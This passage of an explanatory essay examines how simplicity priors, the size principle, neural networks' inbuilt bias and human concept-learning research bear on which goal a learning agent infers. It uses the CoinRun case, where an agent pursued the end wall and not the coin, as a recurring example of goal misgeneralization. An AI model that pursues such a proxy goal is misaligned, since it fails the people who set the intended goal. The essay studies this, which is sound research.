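All three languages can express the same goals, and both new words are plain English. Yet one word makes the coin goal more probable than the end-wall goal, while the other makes it nine times less probable. Library learning adds words like these automatically. A library learned from treasure hunts would probably contain something like "collect", and one learned from races would contain "finish". Predicting which goal the learner will prefer therefore requires looking at the earlier tasks as well as the finished vocabulary.

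### Does the choice of language wash out?

There is a well-known argument that the choice of language shouldn't matter much. It concerns *universal* languages, which can express any computation. (The coin grammar is far too small to be one.) If A and B are both universal, someone can write an interpreter for B in A. Putting that interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program. Write K_A(x) for the length of the shortest A program that produces x, known as the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x in A. Then:

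K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

Here c is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant, a result called the *invariance theorem*.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice of language matters only for short data sequences, because predictions eventually stop depending on it. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) similarly states that Bayesian updating overrides, after finitely many steps, any difference in priors due to the language.

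The constant can greatly change the odds between two goals because it appears in an exponent. Even if each interpreter were only ten bits long, which is unrealistically short, switching languages could make one goal ten bits shorter and its rival ten bits longer, changing the odds between them by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Data can overcome that factor if the goals predict different data, but otherwise the constant can decide which goal wins. The theorem also doesn't limit how large the constant may be. Sterkenburg points out that if someone fixes a sequence first and then picks the two languages, the gap between the sequence's complexities in them "can be literally anything".

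*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives an example in which a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones in a "natural" language, but more complex in a "gruesome" one. A learner that has seen only zeros has no evidence about which language to use, and the two languages can lead it to opposite predictions about the next digit.

Even the mathematical guarantees for Bayesian prediction don't rule out a bad prediction the first time the goals disagree. These guarantees limit *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a learner gave to what actually happened. Sterkenburg proves that a Bayesian learner's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its pool by at most −log w, where w is the hypothesis's prior weight. If the pool contains only the three coin-game goals with their original weights, the coin goal has a weight of 0.25, so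 the learner's total loss can exceed the coin goal's by at most 2 bits. In the first level with the coin on a ledge, the learner gives the player's run a probability of 0.275, while the coin goal gives it 0.95. The learner's loss on that level alone is 1.8 bits higher than the coin goal's. The guarantee doesn't limit when this loss occurs, so it can come on the first day of deployment, after a million perfect training levels.

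*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* also suggests, as a possible defence, giving the learner prior knowledge before the data. If the learner first reads all existing scientific knowledge, its data are no longer short, and the choice of language should matter much less. For the coin game, the useful prior knowledge would include many records of what people want agents to do in games. This would work for much the same reason as refitting the grammar and have the same limit, since general knowledge of what people want might still leave two goals almost equally probable.

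Choosing the simplest language doesn't help either. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) observes that deciding which language is simplest already requires a measure of simplicity, which leads to a regress. Sterkenburg argues that every predictor a computer can run corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so favours "simple" hypotheses in some sense. The advice to prefer simplicity therefore gives no guidance until someone specifies which descriptions should be short. A human-fitted prior specifies this, but the case for it has to rest on evidence about people and the goals they set, because the theory of universal languages doesn't single out human vocabulary.

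### When a teacher chooses the examples

Two hypotheses can both fit the data but give it different probabilities. Suppose a teacher thinks of a set of whole numbers from 1 to 100 and draws three members at random, with replacement: 20, 60 and 90. All three are even and also multiples of ten. There are 50 even numbers but only 10 multiples of ten, so the probability of drawing these three in order is 1/50³ if the set is the even numbers and 1/10³, or 125 times higher, if it is the multiples of ten. Cognitive scientists call this the *size principle*: when examples are drawn at random from the concept itself, narrower hypotheses that fit them gain probability relative to broader ones, and the advantage grows with each example. If the numbers came from elsewhere and the teacher only confirmed that they belonged to the set, both hypotheses would predict the teacher's answers perfectly and neither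 would gain on the other.

In the coin game, the size principle can leave the two goals tied or even make things worse. Suppose the coin could lie in any of 20 places, and the learner assumes that a teacher draws training examples at random from all possible successes. Under reach(coin), there are 20 possible successes, one for each coin position, with the player touching the coin. There are also 20 under reach(end wall), with the player at the wall instead. Each goal gives each training example a probability of 1/20, so the two remain tied.

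A narrower goal, "reach the coin when it is against the end wall", allows only one arrangement and gives each example a probability of 1. Even if its program is ten bits longer than reach(coin), it becomes the more probable goal after three examples, because the examples favor it by a factor of 20³, or 8,000, while the prior favors reach(coin) by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. After thousands of levels, the learner would be practically certain that coins elsewhere don't count. This could be the right conclusion if a teacher had kept putting the coin in the same place, since a teacher who wanted the agent to collect coins anywhere would probably have moved it. But in CoinRun a level generator placed the coin, so its position was not evidence of what anyone wanted. A learner that treats accidents of the training set as a teacher's choices will learn goals that are too narrow.

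### The simplicity bias already in the network

A neural network has a prior over the functions it can compute, even though it has no grammar, and researchers can measure this prior in small cases. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. The team set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity, K, from how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers.

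The probability that a random network computes a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The classic program prior has the same form. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which cancels the fall in probability, so random networks compute simple functions about as often as complex ones. If every function were equally likely, almost all random networks would compute complex functions.

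Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias explains good generalization by weakening it, which they did by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones. The researchers trained networks with the original bias and networks with the weaker one on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors. 2^64 functions fit those training data equally well, so, as with the coin, only the prior can separate them. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the remaining inputs when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The researchers could also predict fairly well how complex the learned functions would be by multiplying the measured prior by the likelihood. They found similar patterns with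 two standard sets of images, though these were too large for them to calculate the likelihoods.

The strongly biased network most often learned a function simpler than the target. That is harmless if the simpler function agrees with the target on new inputs. When the function is a goal, learning a simpler one than intended can cause the failure seen in CoinRun, where the agent learned to go to the right end of the level instead of to the coin.

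Training can add to this bias. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that keeping a network's weights small, which is standard practice, is a very strong prior for short programs. Sterkenburg doubts that such results justify treating the network's bias as a stand-in for a universal simplicity prior. The bias Mingard and colleagues measured matches one family of compression methods, and he argues that the useful next question is which kinds of data it suits.

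Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, asked when a network gives up a simple shortcut for a better rule. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was also a clue, but an unreliable one. In their theory, the network acts as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

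total cost = L + N × D

The network should favour the rule with the lowest L + ND, where L is the rule's description length in bits, N is the number of training images, and D is the average number of extra bits the rule needs per image because it predicts imperfectly. If the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule but saves 0.1 bits per image, the network should switch from colour to shape at about 20,000 images. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. If colour predicted the training labels as well as shape did, D would be the same for both rules, and no amount of data would make the network switch.

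More data could also lead networks away from the intended rule. In another version, each image carried a small watermark that revealed its source, and combining this clue with the others predicted the training labels better than shape alone. Because there were many watermarks to learn, the networks relied on shape while data were limited, then switched to the watermarks once they had enough images. The simplicity bias had favored the intended rule while data were limited because the unwanted rule was more complex.

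To estimate L, Marty and colleagues measured how much extra error a network makes on new examples before it has fully learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it quickly. "Smaller than 5" is a very simple rule for an adult who already knows the digits, but an untrained network has to learn the digits' shapes from nothing, while it receives colour directly in its input. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers L for complex rules because the network has already learned some of the structure they need. This would have much the same effect as adding "collect" to the coin grammar.

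Some differences between people and networks don't come from experience with digits. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarizes evidence that transformers, the networks behind most language models, typically learn patterns involving few inputs before patterns that depend on many at once. The rule "an odd number of these seven switches are on" is short to write, but it would be hard for a network with this tendency to learn because the answer depends on all seven switches together. The green channel in the maze experiments, by contrast, was easy for a network to use but hard for a person to name.

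It is less clear how this carries over from functions to goals. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post about the CoinRun result, suggests that an agent tends to adopt whichever successful goal needs the fewest network parameters. In a space with three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to run into a surface. The post does not test this, and a commenter objected that the order in which the network learns things may matter more. The post also notes that its argument is about policies, because the parameters encode how the agent acts, so it assumes that simple goals allow simple policies. That assumption can fail, since "win at chess" is a very short goal but nobody has a short policy for doing it. A prior over written goals and a network's bias over policies could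 therefore rank the same candidates differently.

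## Do people learn concepts as if they were short programs?

Most of the evidence that could support a human-fitted prior comes from experiments on how people learn *concepts*, the mental categories they use to tell triangles from squares or loans from gifts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that people think in an inner *language of thought*. On this view, the mind has basic concepts, called *primitives*, and rules for combining them, much as a programming language has basic operations and a grammar.

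The modern version adds a prior over programs built from primitives, and the learner updates this prior by Bayes' rule. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, want the theory to explain both how people recombine what they know to describe situations they have never met and why they hold their beliefs with varying confidence. Advocates don't usually claim that all thinking works this way. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, accept that people also think by mental simulation, and that everyday categories of natural things may need a different theory.

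### Shorter rules are easier to learn

If people think in such a language, they should find a concept easier to learn when its shortest description is shorter. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested this by showing 215 people pictures of amoebas. The amoebas varied in three or four features with two possible values each, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Participants had 10 to 20 seconds to study the full set of possible amoebas, sorted into examples and non-examples of a species. They then classified the amoebas one by one.

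Feldman measured each concept by its *Boolean complexity*, which is the number of features mentioned in the shortest equivalent formula built from "and", "or" and "not". "Large and round, or large and not round" mentions four features, but it shortens to "large", so its complexity is 1. The table applies this measure to six types of concept that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied in 1961, with invented features for illustration:

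| Type | Example of a rule | Boolean complexity | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Small | 1 | Easiest |
| II | Both large and round, or neither | 4 | Second easiest |
| III, IV, V | Small, except that of the round, shaded ones only the large one counts | 6 | About equal |
| VI | Has none or exactly two of: large, round, shaded | 10 | Hardest |

Ranking the six types by complexity gives the same order as ranking them by how many errors people made. Across all 41 types that Feldman tested, complexity and labelling together explained half the variation in accuracy. People learned more easily when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled "examples". This labelling effect may also explain why people learn "large and round" more easily than "large or round", although both have a complexity of 2. "Large and round" picks out one of the four combinations of size and shape, while "large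 or round" picks out three.

Complexity explained only half the variation, and within groups of similar concepts the share ranged from 37% to 98%. Participants had also seen every amoeba before the test, so the experiment measured how well they remembered a concept, not how they extended it to new cases.

Feldman concluded that a concept's difficulty reflects its intrinsic mathematical complexity, not a peculiarly human bias. If so, designers would hardly need to fit a prior to people. But the complexity of type VI depends on the language its rule is written in. With an operation for "an even number of these features", the rule would be among the shortest in the table. People find type VI very hard, which suggests that they don't have such an operation ready when they look at amoebas, even though they can count.

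### Rules or remembered examples?

Many psychologists doubt that people use rules much. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* notes that most contemporary theories of concept learning assume that people store individual examples, or *exemplars*. In an exemplar model, a person classifies a new object by its similarity to the stored ones. One reason to favour such models is that categories have better and worse members, whereas a rule either applies or doesn't. A robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does.

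The rational-rules model of Goodman and colleagues, whose grammar-based prior the previous section used, produces graded judgments from strict rules. A learner who is unsure which rule is right will be most confident about objects that fit all the plausible rules. Goodman and colleagues compared the model with data from a classic task in which people learn to sort nine objects with four yes-or-no features into categories A and B, then classify seven new ones. People put one new object, coded 0000, in category A 82% of the time, more often than nearly all the examples of A they had studied. The model reproduces this result because its best rules all put 0000 in A.

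Some details of how people classify objects had looked like evidence that they store examples. Object 0101 differs from 0000 in two features, while 0010 and 1000 each differ in only one. Yet people put 0101 in category A 78% of the time, compared with 64% for 0010 and 61% for 1000. In the rational-rules model, this happens because the two most probable rules are "feature 1 is 0" and "feature 3 is 0". Object 0101 satisfies both, while the other two satisfy only one each.

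The model explained 98% of the variation in people's average judgments with one adjustable parameter, while a standard exemplar model explained 96% with at least four. This difference in fit is too small to decide between the theories, so the case for rules here is mostly that the rule model needs fewer parameters.

Each person's pattern of answers is more informative than the averages. Goodman and colleagues assumed that each person holds a single rule, drawn at random from the posterior, and sometimes makes a mistake. This model explained 85% of the variation in how often each complete pattern of seven answers occurred. A model that matched the average for every question but treated the answers as independent explained only 24%. An older theory, in which people learn a rule plus exceptions, explained 86%, though with more parameters. Differences between people are therefore compatible with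 each person using a rule, but a prior fitted to averages describes a population and may not describe any particular user.

Goodman and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary life, in which 47 students saw five to eight labelled amoebas and then classified all 128 possible ones. The model again accounted for their judgments. In *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs had people learn visual patterns such as ABA, in which the first and last parts match. A program-based model predicted people's generalizations significantly better than two exemplar models did, one of which measured similarity with a deep neural network. Two objects can both fit ABA without having any parts in common, so how similar they look is a poor guide to whether they share the pattern.

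### Reading the primitives off people's mistakes

Because each language makes different concepts short, researchers can infer which language people probably use from which concepts they find easy. For example, the rule "red or square, but not both" takes four mentions of features when written with "and", "or" and "not" (red and not square, or square and not red). With an operation for "one or the other but not both", it takes two, the same as plain "red or square". If people find "red or square, but not both" harder than "red or square", that is evidence that the operation isn't one of their primitives.

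Piantadosi and colleagues did this on a large scale. They recruited 1,596 people online to learn the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". On each trial, participants saw one to five coloured shapes, judged which were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. A participant had 25 trials to learn a concept, and the study used 108 concepts in total. The researchers wrote several candidate languages and built a Bayesian learner for each. They fitted the weights of each language's operations, along with settings for noise and forgetting, to people's answers on one sequence of shapes. Then they checked how well the learner predicted other people's answers, including their mistakes, on a different sequence.

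These are the results for the concepts that need only simple logic. The third column gives the logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to people's answers, as a distance from the best model's score:

| Model | Operations | Points behind the best | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Boolean | and, or, not, implies, if and only if | 0 | 88% |
| Biconditional | and, or, not, if and only if | 8 | 88% |
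| Two fixed formats | and, or, not, in a set order | 36 and 47 | 89% |
| Simple Boolean | and, or, not | 130 | 87% |
| NAND | only "not both" | 519 | 84% |
| Full Boolean without a preference for short rules | same as full Boolean | 2,825 | 77% |
| Exemplar model | none | 7,338 | 55% |

The preference for short rules mattered much more than the exact choice of operations. NAND can express everything the other languages can using a single operation, but it predicted people's answers less well because it makes ordinary ideas long. The top four languages were too close to rank. Their order changed when the researchers repeated the fitting, and a statistical test that compared the models answer by answer didn't distinguish even simple Boolean from the best one. The exemplar model's score counts against one version of exemplar theory, but people in this task had to work out what a word means,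 which encourages them to look for a rule.

Other concepts referred to the rest of the set, such as "there is another object of the same shape". For all 108 concepts together, the best language added "there exists", "for all" and "at most one", and explained 66% of the variation, compared with 58% for full Boolean alone. Operations that range over properties, as in "there is some colour that they all share", made the predictions worse whatever else was in the language. People can understand that sentence, so the result suggests only that they don't readily guess such rules from examples.

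These conclusions depend on which languages Piantadosi and colleagues compared and on the 108 concepts, which they chose by hand. They point out that few of the concepts required counting, so operations such as "exactly two" had little chance to prove useful. They also took the features as given, although these are part of each language's vocabulary. Goodman and colleagues describe an older finding that people easily learn a category whose boundary lies at one value of a single feature, but struggle when the same boundary is rotated by 45 degrees so that it depends on two features. A language with the rotated features as its primitives would wrongly predict that the rotated category is the easier one to learn.

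The participants sometimes appeared to learn proxies themselves. When wudsy meant "blue, and some object has the same shape", their mistakes were consistent with having learned just "blue", which gives the right answer most of the time. In other cases, people could score well by learning "one of the largest" instead of "the single largest". A learner with a perfectly human prior would presumably learn the same proxies. When the researchers asked people what wudsy meant, people learning two different concepts gave the same answer, "tallest", which leaves unclear whether ties count.

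### From categories to procedures

The programs discussed so far have been logical formulas. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, used programs that draw handwritten characters. They collected 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, along with the pen strokes people made when drawing them. Their model represents each character as a procedure that specifies which strokes to make, what smaller movements make up each stroke, and where the strokes join. It learned from people's drawings in 30 of the alphabets which strokes and joins are common, so its prior was fitted to human data.

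After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the model had to find another drawing of the same character among 20 candidates. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people, and the deep-learning systems of the day did worse than both. When the model and people each drew new versions of a character, judges often couldn't tell which were the model's. Handwriting suits this approach unusually well because a pen produces each character stroke by stroke, while it is less obvious what the equivalent of a stroke would be for other concepts, such as a chair.

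*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) tested how people learn procedures with no picture to guide them. About 390 participants tried to learn 100 functions that turn one list of numbers into another. On each trial they saw an input list, typed their prediction and then saw the correct output. One function turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone worked it out within three examples. About half of the participants never learned another function, which returns the third, second and first items, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh items.

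People averaged 52% correct, and the chance of typing the right list by luck is negligible. Those with no programming experience scored almost as well as those with a lot of it, 49% against 53%. So the ability to learn such procedures doesn't seem to come from being taught to code.

The hard part for a model is finding the right program among an enormous number of candidates. Rule and colleagues' model has operations that revise programs as well as operations that act on lists. To learn the doubling function, it first memorizes an example. It then splits the example into steps, so that 1 becomes 1, 1 and 3 becomes 3, 3. Finally, it lines up the steps and replaces whatever differs between them with a variable, which gives the rule that x becomes x, x.

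With 5,000 search steps per trial, this model performed at about the human level. A conventional program learner needed 500,000, and its performance fell sharply with only 5,000. Even 5,000 may be too many for a person. Participants typically answered within 15 seconds, so if each idea takes half a second or more, they may consider only a few dozen. The revising model stayed within the range of human performance with just 20 steps.

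The model's successes depended on which revisions the researchers had supplied. It failed completely on 12 functions, all of which involve repeating a step along the list. These included adding up the items, finding the largest and reversing the list, each of which people got right more than half the time. Most people already have words for all three, while the model had to build each function from operations such as "first item" and "the rest".

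### Which kind of shortness do people want?

A short program can be slow to find or run. Rule and colleagues' model had two priors, one favouring a short finished program and one favouring a short series of revisions leading to it. Removing either one made the model perform much worse. People may therefore prefer a rule partly because it is easy to reach from the examples they see, and its length alone doesn't measure that.

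Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018), in *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, gave people problems in which a compact set of instructions could require more actions than a longer one. As an illustration, a cleaning robot could be told to "sweep every row", which is short but sends it over floor that is already clean. A longer list of only the dirty squares would save movement. People cared more about keeping the instructions simple than about saving actions. Training by reward often favours saving actions instead, because many reward functions penalize wasted steps. A prior fitted to programs that people write could therefore favour policies that are easy to read but somewhat inefficient.

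### Order, memory and limited search

The order in which people see examples affects the concept they infer, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order if the hypotheses treat the examples as independent. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) revisits an experiment in which Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman showed people members of an unknown set of numbers one at a time. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and kept to it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. Those who saw the same seven numbers with 31 near the end settled on multiples of three and disregarded the 31. Having to memorize three unrelated numbers during the task made people cling more strongly to their first idea.

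In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024), Zhao, Lucas and Bramley found a similar effect with rules that contain simpler rules. People who saw the simpler rule first could store and reuse it, while people who saw the same evidence in a different order often arrived at a different rule. This is a small-scale form of library learning, and it means that a person's vocabulary can change during one experiment.

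These results rule out a learner that weighs every possible program at every step. Defenders of the language of thought reply that people apply roughly the right rule to very few hypotheses. Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a model on this principle that keeps a small pool of hypotheses, written in English and checked in Python as in the few-shot learner described earlier. Its prior favours hypotheses with shorter English descriptions. When a new example arrives, the language model GPT-4 generates revisions, and the system drops poor hypotheses and copies good ones. The system can't choose a hypothesis that never enters the pool, so early examples have a lasting influence. Reducing the pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 reproduced the effect of memorizing the extra numbers.

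The model also predicted how hard people find each of 250 list functions, including the 100 from Rule and colleagues. With five suggestions per example, it matched people's average accuracy far better than the earlier revising model did with 500,000 search steps. It best matched how people's learning progressed from trial to trial on 70 of the original 100 functions. In Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured blocks to discover a secret rule, the model also predicted people's answers better than a Bayesian learner designed for the game. But letting it consider more hypotheses improved the match only up to a point, after which the match got worse.

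Limited search makes it hard to infer a prior from human behaviour. People may rarely propose a rule because they find it implausible or because it doesn't occur to them. A model that assumes exhaustive search attributes the rarity to the prior in both cases, so the inferred prior could penalize a goal that people would have accepted at once if someone had suggested it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to rate the plausibility of complete candidate rules, as well as recording the rules they propose unaided.

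GPT-4 on its own didn't reproduce the human pattern in these tasks. But the model that succeeded relies on GPT-4's suggestions, which come from training on human writing. Its success therefore doesn't explain how people get their vocabulary, though it does suggest that ordinary English already contains a good approximation of that vocabulary.

### Does the learner need programs at all?

A neural network can show human-like biases without storing any rule. In *meta-learning*, a network is trained on thousands of small learning problems until it can solve a new one from a few examples. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained one on many small invented languages, and it then interpreted new combinations of words much as people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues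 fine-tuned a language model on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every case, it predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialised cognitive models did.

Results like these weaken the inference from "a program model fits the data" to "people have programs in their heads". A network trained on problems drawn from a program prior can learn the prior without ever representing a program. Piriyakulkij and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, with meta-learned networks describing fast, intuitive judgments and their own model describing slower reasoning that people can put into words.

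The format in which the brain stores concepts matters less for choosing a prior than whether the prior ranks hypotheses the way people do. The format matters more for reading a goal. Some human concepts are hard to define, such as Piriyakulkij and colleagues' examples of "chair" and "dog walking". If an intended goal depends on such a concept, a prior over readable programs may push the learner towards a tidy definition that leaves out some of the cases people care about.

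### What can a designer borrow?

The best-supported vocabulary is for adults sorting simple objects with clear features. It consists of "and", "or" and "not", plus "there exists", "for all" and "at most one" when objects have to be compared. "If and only if" probably belongs too, with a low weight. For drawing characters, strokes and joins work well. The list-function experiments provide much less evidence about vocabulary, because Rule and colleagues deliberately kept the basic operations to a minimum, gave nearly all the models the same ones, and didn't test rival sets.

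Even in the best-studied domain, a designer still has choices that could change which goal the prior favors, as adding "collect" did in the coin grammar. The rule "open the gate if and only if the light is green" mentions features twice in a language that has "if and only if" and four times in one that doesn't. The human data are compatible with both languages.

The weights are less certain than the vocabulary. Piantadosi and colleagues generally had to flatten their priors to match people, which suggests that grammar-based priors tend to penalize length too heavily. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used a different penalty in each of three domains. If length means the number of words in all of them, the prior favors a 5-word hypothesis over a 15-word one by a factor of 3 for list functions, 9 for Zendo and about 22,000 for sets of numbers. A designer therefore can't take a single per-word penalty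 from this research and apply it to a new task. None of these weights come from people describing what they want an agent to do, so the relative plausibility of "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" has to be measured separately.

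## Do people represent goals as programs, and how do they infer them?

A concept sorts things into those that fit and those that don't. A goal can also require several steps in a fixed order, allow partial success, and make some successes worth more than others. Reinforcement learning traditionally treats every goal as maximizing future reward. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) consider this insufficient, both for people who specify goals for machines and for agents that set their own. Findings about amoebas and alien words may therefore not carry over to goals, and there is far less research on goals themselves.

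### Games that people invent

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked people online to invent games. Each participant explored a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, then described a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers kept 98 games and translated each one by hand into a DSL. A program in this language takes a recording of someone's play and returns a score. "Throw a ball into the bin" looks roughly like this:

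```
then
    once (agent_holds ball)
    hold (not agent_holds ball) and (in_motion ball)
    once (not in_motion ball) and (in bin ball)
```

The player holds the ball, then the ball moves with nobody holding it, and then it lies still in the bin. The program has no word for "throw", though one would shorten many of the games. The games used 126 patterns like the ones on these lines, counting patterns that differ only in their objects as the same. The five most common patterns accounted for almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. A library learned from these games would therefore shorten the common parts a lot but barely shorten the unusual ones.

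The translations show that programs can express goals of this kind, but not that people store them as programs. The researchers wrote the programs themselves and extended the language when a game didn't fit. They also left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex to model, according to the preprint, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024). They doubt that a goal such as "I want to do well in school" has an obvious program.

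Their next step comes close to building a human-fitted prior over goals. They described each game by 89 features, such as the size of its program, whether any part was redundant, and whether its parts referred to one another. A game's score is a weighted sum of its features:

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

Here φ(g) lists the features of game g and θ lists their weights. The researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random piece of its program with a randomly generated one. Training then adjusted θ to raise the probability of picking the human game over its damaged copies. Each game's probability of being picked was proportional to e^f, so a human game whose f was 2 higher than that of a single damaged copy would be picked 88% of the time.

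An algorithm then searched for new games with high scores. One hundred new participants rated human games and two kinds of generated game without knowing which was which. "Matched" games had the same broad make-up as a particular human game, such as one ball-throwing element and a set-up step. "Unmatched" games had combinations that no participant had used. These are the estimated differences in ratings, after allowing for differences between raters and between games:

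| Quality | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

The differences in the first column and the 0.49 for creativity are not statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. For human-likeness, the data are compatible with human games scoring about 0.7 higher than matched ones, which is half their lead over unmatched ones. Raters saw English descriptions that GPT-4 helped produce from the programs, so the ratings don't show that people can read the DSL.

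The unmatched games are the harder test because a prior has to rank goals that nobody in the data suggested. One such game awards 40 points for every dodgeball in a bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the same bin. It is hard to see why anyone would want to score a game this way, even though each part of the rule is easy to read.

A preference for short programs played little part in this model. It has features for a program's size and depth but no explicit length penalty, and Davidson and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether one would help. They also tried sampling games directly from the grammar, with rule probabilities fitted to the human games. This kind of prior, used in earlier models of concept learning, did much worse, though the comparison relied on the team's own scoring function and not on human raters. The model also got much worse without two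 features that estimate whether a game is physically possible, which the grammar doesn't ensure. It allows a tower of balls, for example, though no participant proposed one. The two features were based on 382 recordings of people playing in the room, which showed, for instance, which objects people had managed to put in the bin.

Even this fitted score might not separate an intended goal from a proxy, because it was fitted to distinguish sensible games from damaged ones, and "reach the coin" and "reach the end wall" are both sensible. The participants were also inventing games to play themselves, and people may want different things from an agent that works for them.

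### Working backwards from actions

People usually have to infer a goal by watching someone act. If someone walks straight towards a cookie jar, an observer can guess before they reach it that they want a cookie, but if they wander around the kitchen first, they may just have come across the jar. *Inverse planning* explains such judgments as Bayesian inference. The observer imagines how a sensible person would act on each possible goal, and favours the goals that make the observed actions likely. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as a model of human judgment. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended it to infer what a person believes and perceives as well as what they want.

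These models gave people very simple goals, such as reaching one place. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, added a grammar that combines simple goals with "and", "or" and "then". Its prior penalizes long expressions, as in the rational-rules model of concepts. A desire can allow several *intentions*, which are ordered lists of things to do. Someone who wants coffee and milk can get either one first. The model assumes that a person chooses an intention I with probability

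P(I) ∝ exp(U(I)/τ)

where U(I) is the reward for fulfilling the desire minus the cost of getting there. When τ is small, the person almost always picks the best intention. When it is large, they often pick a worse one.

The size principle applies to plans as well as numbers. Suppose an agent visits place A and then place C, when the opposite order would have been just as easy. The goals "A then C" and "A and C" are equally long, so the prior gives them equal probability. But an agent with the goal "A then C" would always take this order, while an agent with the goal "A and C" would take it half the time. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the order mattered, and they rise to 4 to 1 if the agent does the same the next day.

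In the experiment, 33 people watched an agent visit up to three places over one or two days, in 19 different scenarios. For each scenario, they rated how strongly they believed the agent had each of three desires. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with these ratings. A simpler version, which kept the preference for short desires but checked only whether the actions satisfied each one, had a correlation of 0.80. People also became more confident that the order mattered when they saw the agent repeat it. Their judgments therefore reflected how well a desire explained the route, not just how simple it was. But the three desires were the ones the model had ranked highest, so the experiment doesn't show which desires people would have thought of unaided.

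Inverse planning doesn't reveal whether the goal in CoinRun is the coin or the end wall, because the best route to both is the same when the coin is against the wall.

### Six shots at a bin

*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, a companion study by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, combined invented goals with inverse planning. Participants chose an angle and a power to fire a ball into a scene with bins, conveyor belts and portals. They invented goals, listed the points for each achievement, and recorded at least six shots at each goal. A language model drafted translations of the resulting 394 goals into programs, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

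Because the outcome depends on a single shot, a computer can simulate all 36,000 combinations of angle and power and score each one under any goal. The researchers smoothed these scores, so that near misses earned some credit, and converted them into a probability for every shot. Given a participant's shots and between two and eight candidate goals, the method chose the goal under which those shots were most probable. It did substantially better than chance for every number of candidates, but the team calls it "far from perfect". One possible reason is that the method assumes people always try to score as high as possible, while someone demonstrating a game may deliberately show a range of outcomes.

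The method had no prior over goals, so the study doesn't show whether a prior fitted to humans would have helped. The correct goal was also always on the list of candidates, whereas someone inferring a goal in ordinary life has to think of the candidates first.

Some goals in the study show that a written reward can easily leave out part of what a person means. One participant wanted the ball to enter a crate after bouncing off at least one object or portal, but the scoring gave 10 points for "ball in crate" and didn't mention the bounce. Another wanted the ball to reach a bin through both portals, but awarded 5 points just for landing in it. A program that followed only the points would reward a direct shot in both games, while a person who also read the descriptions would know that a direct shot shouldn't count.

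### What is a key for?

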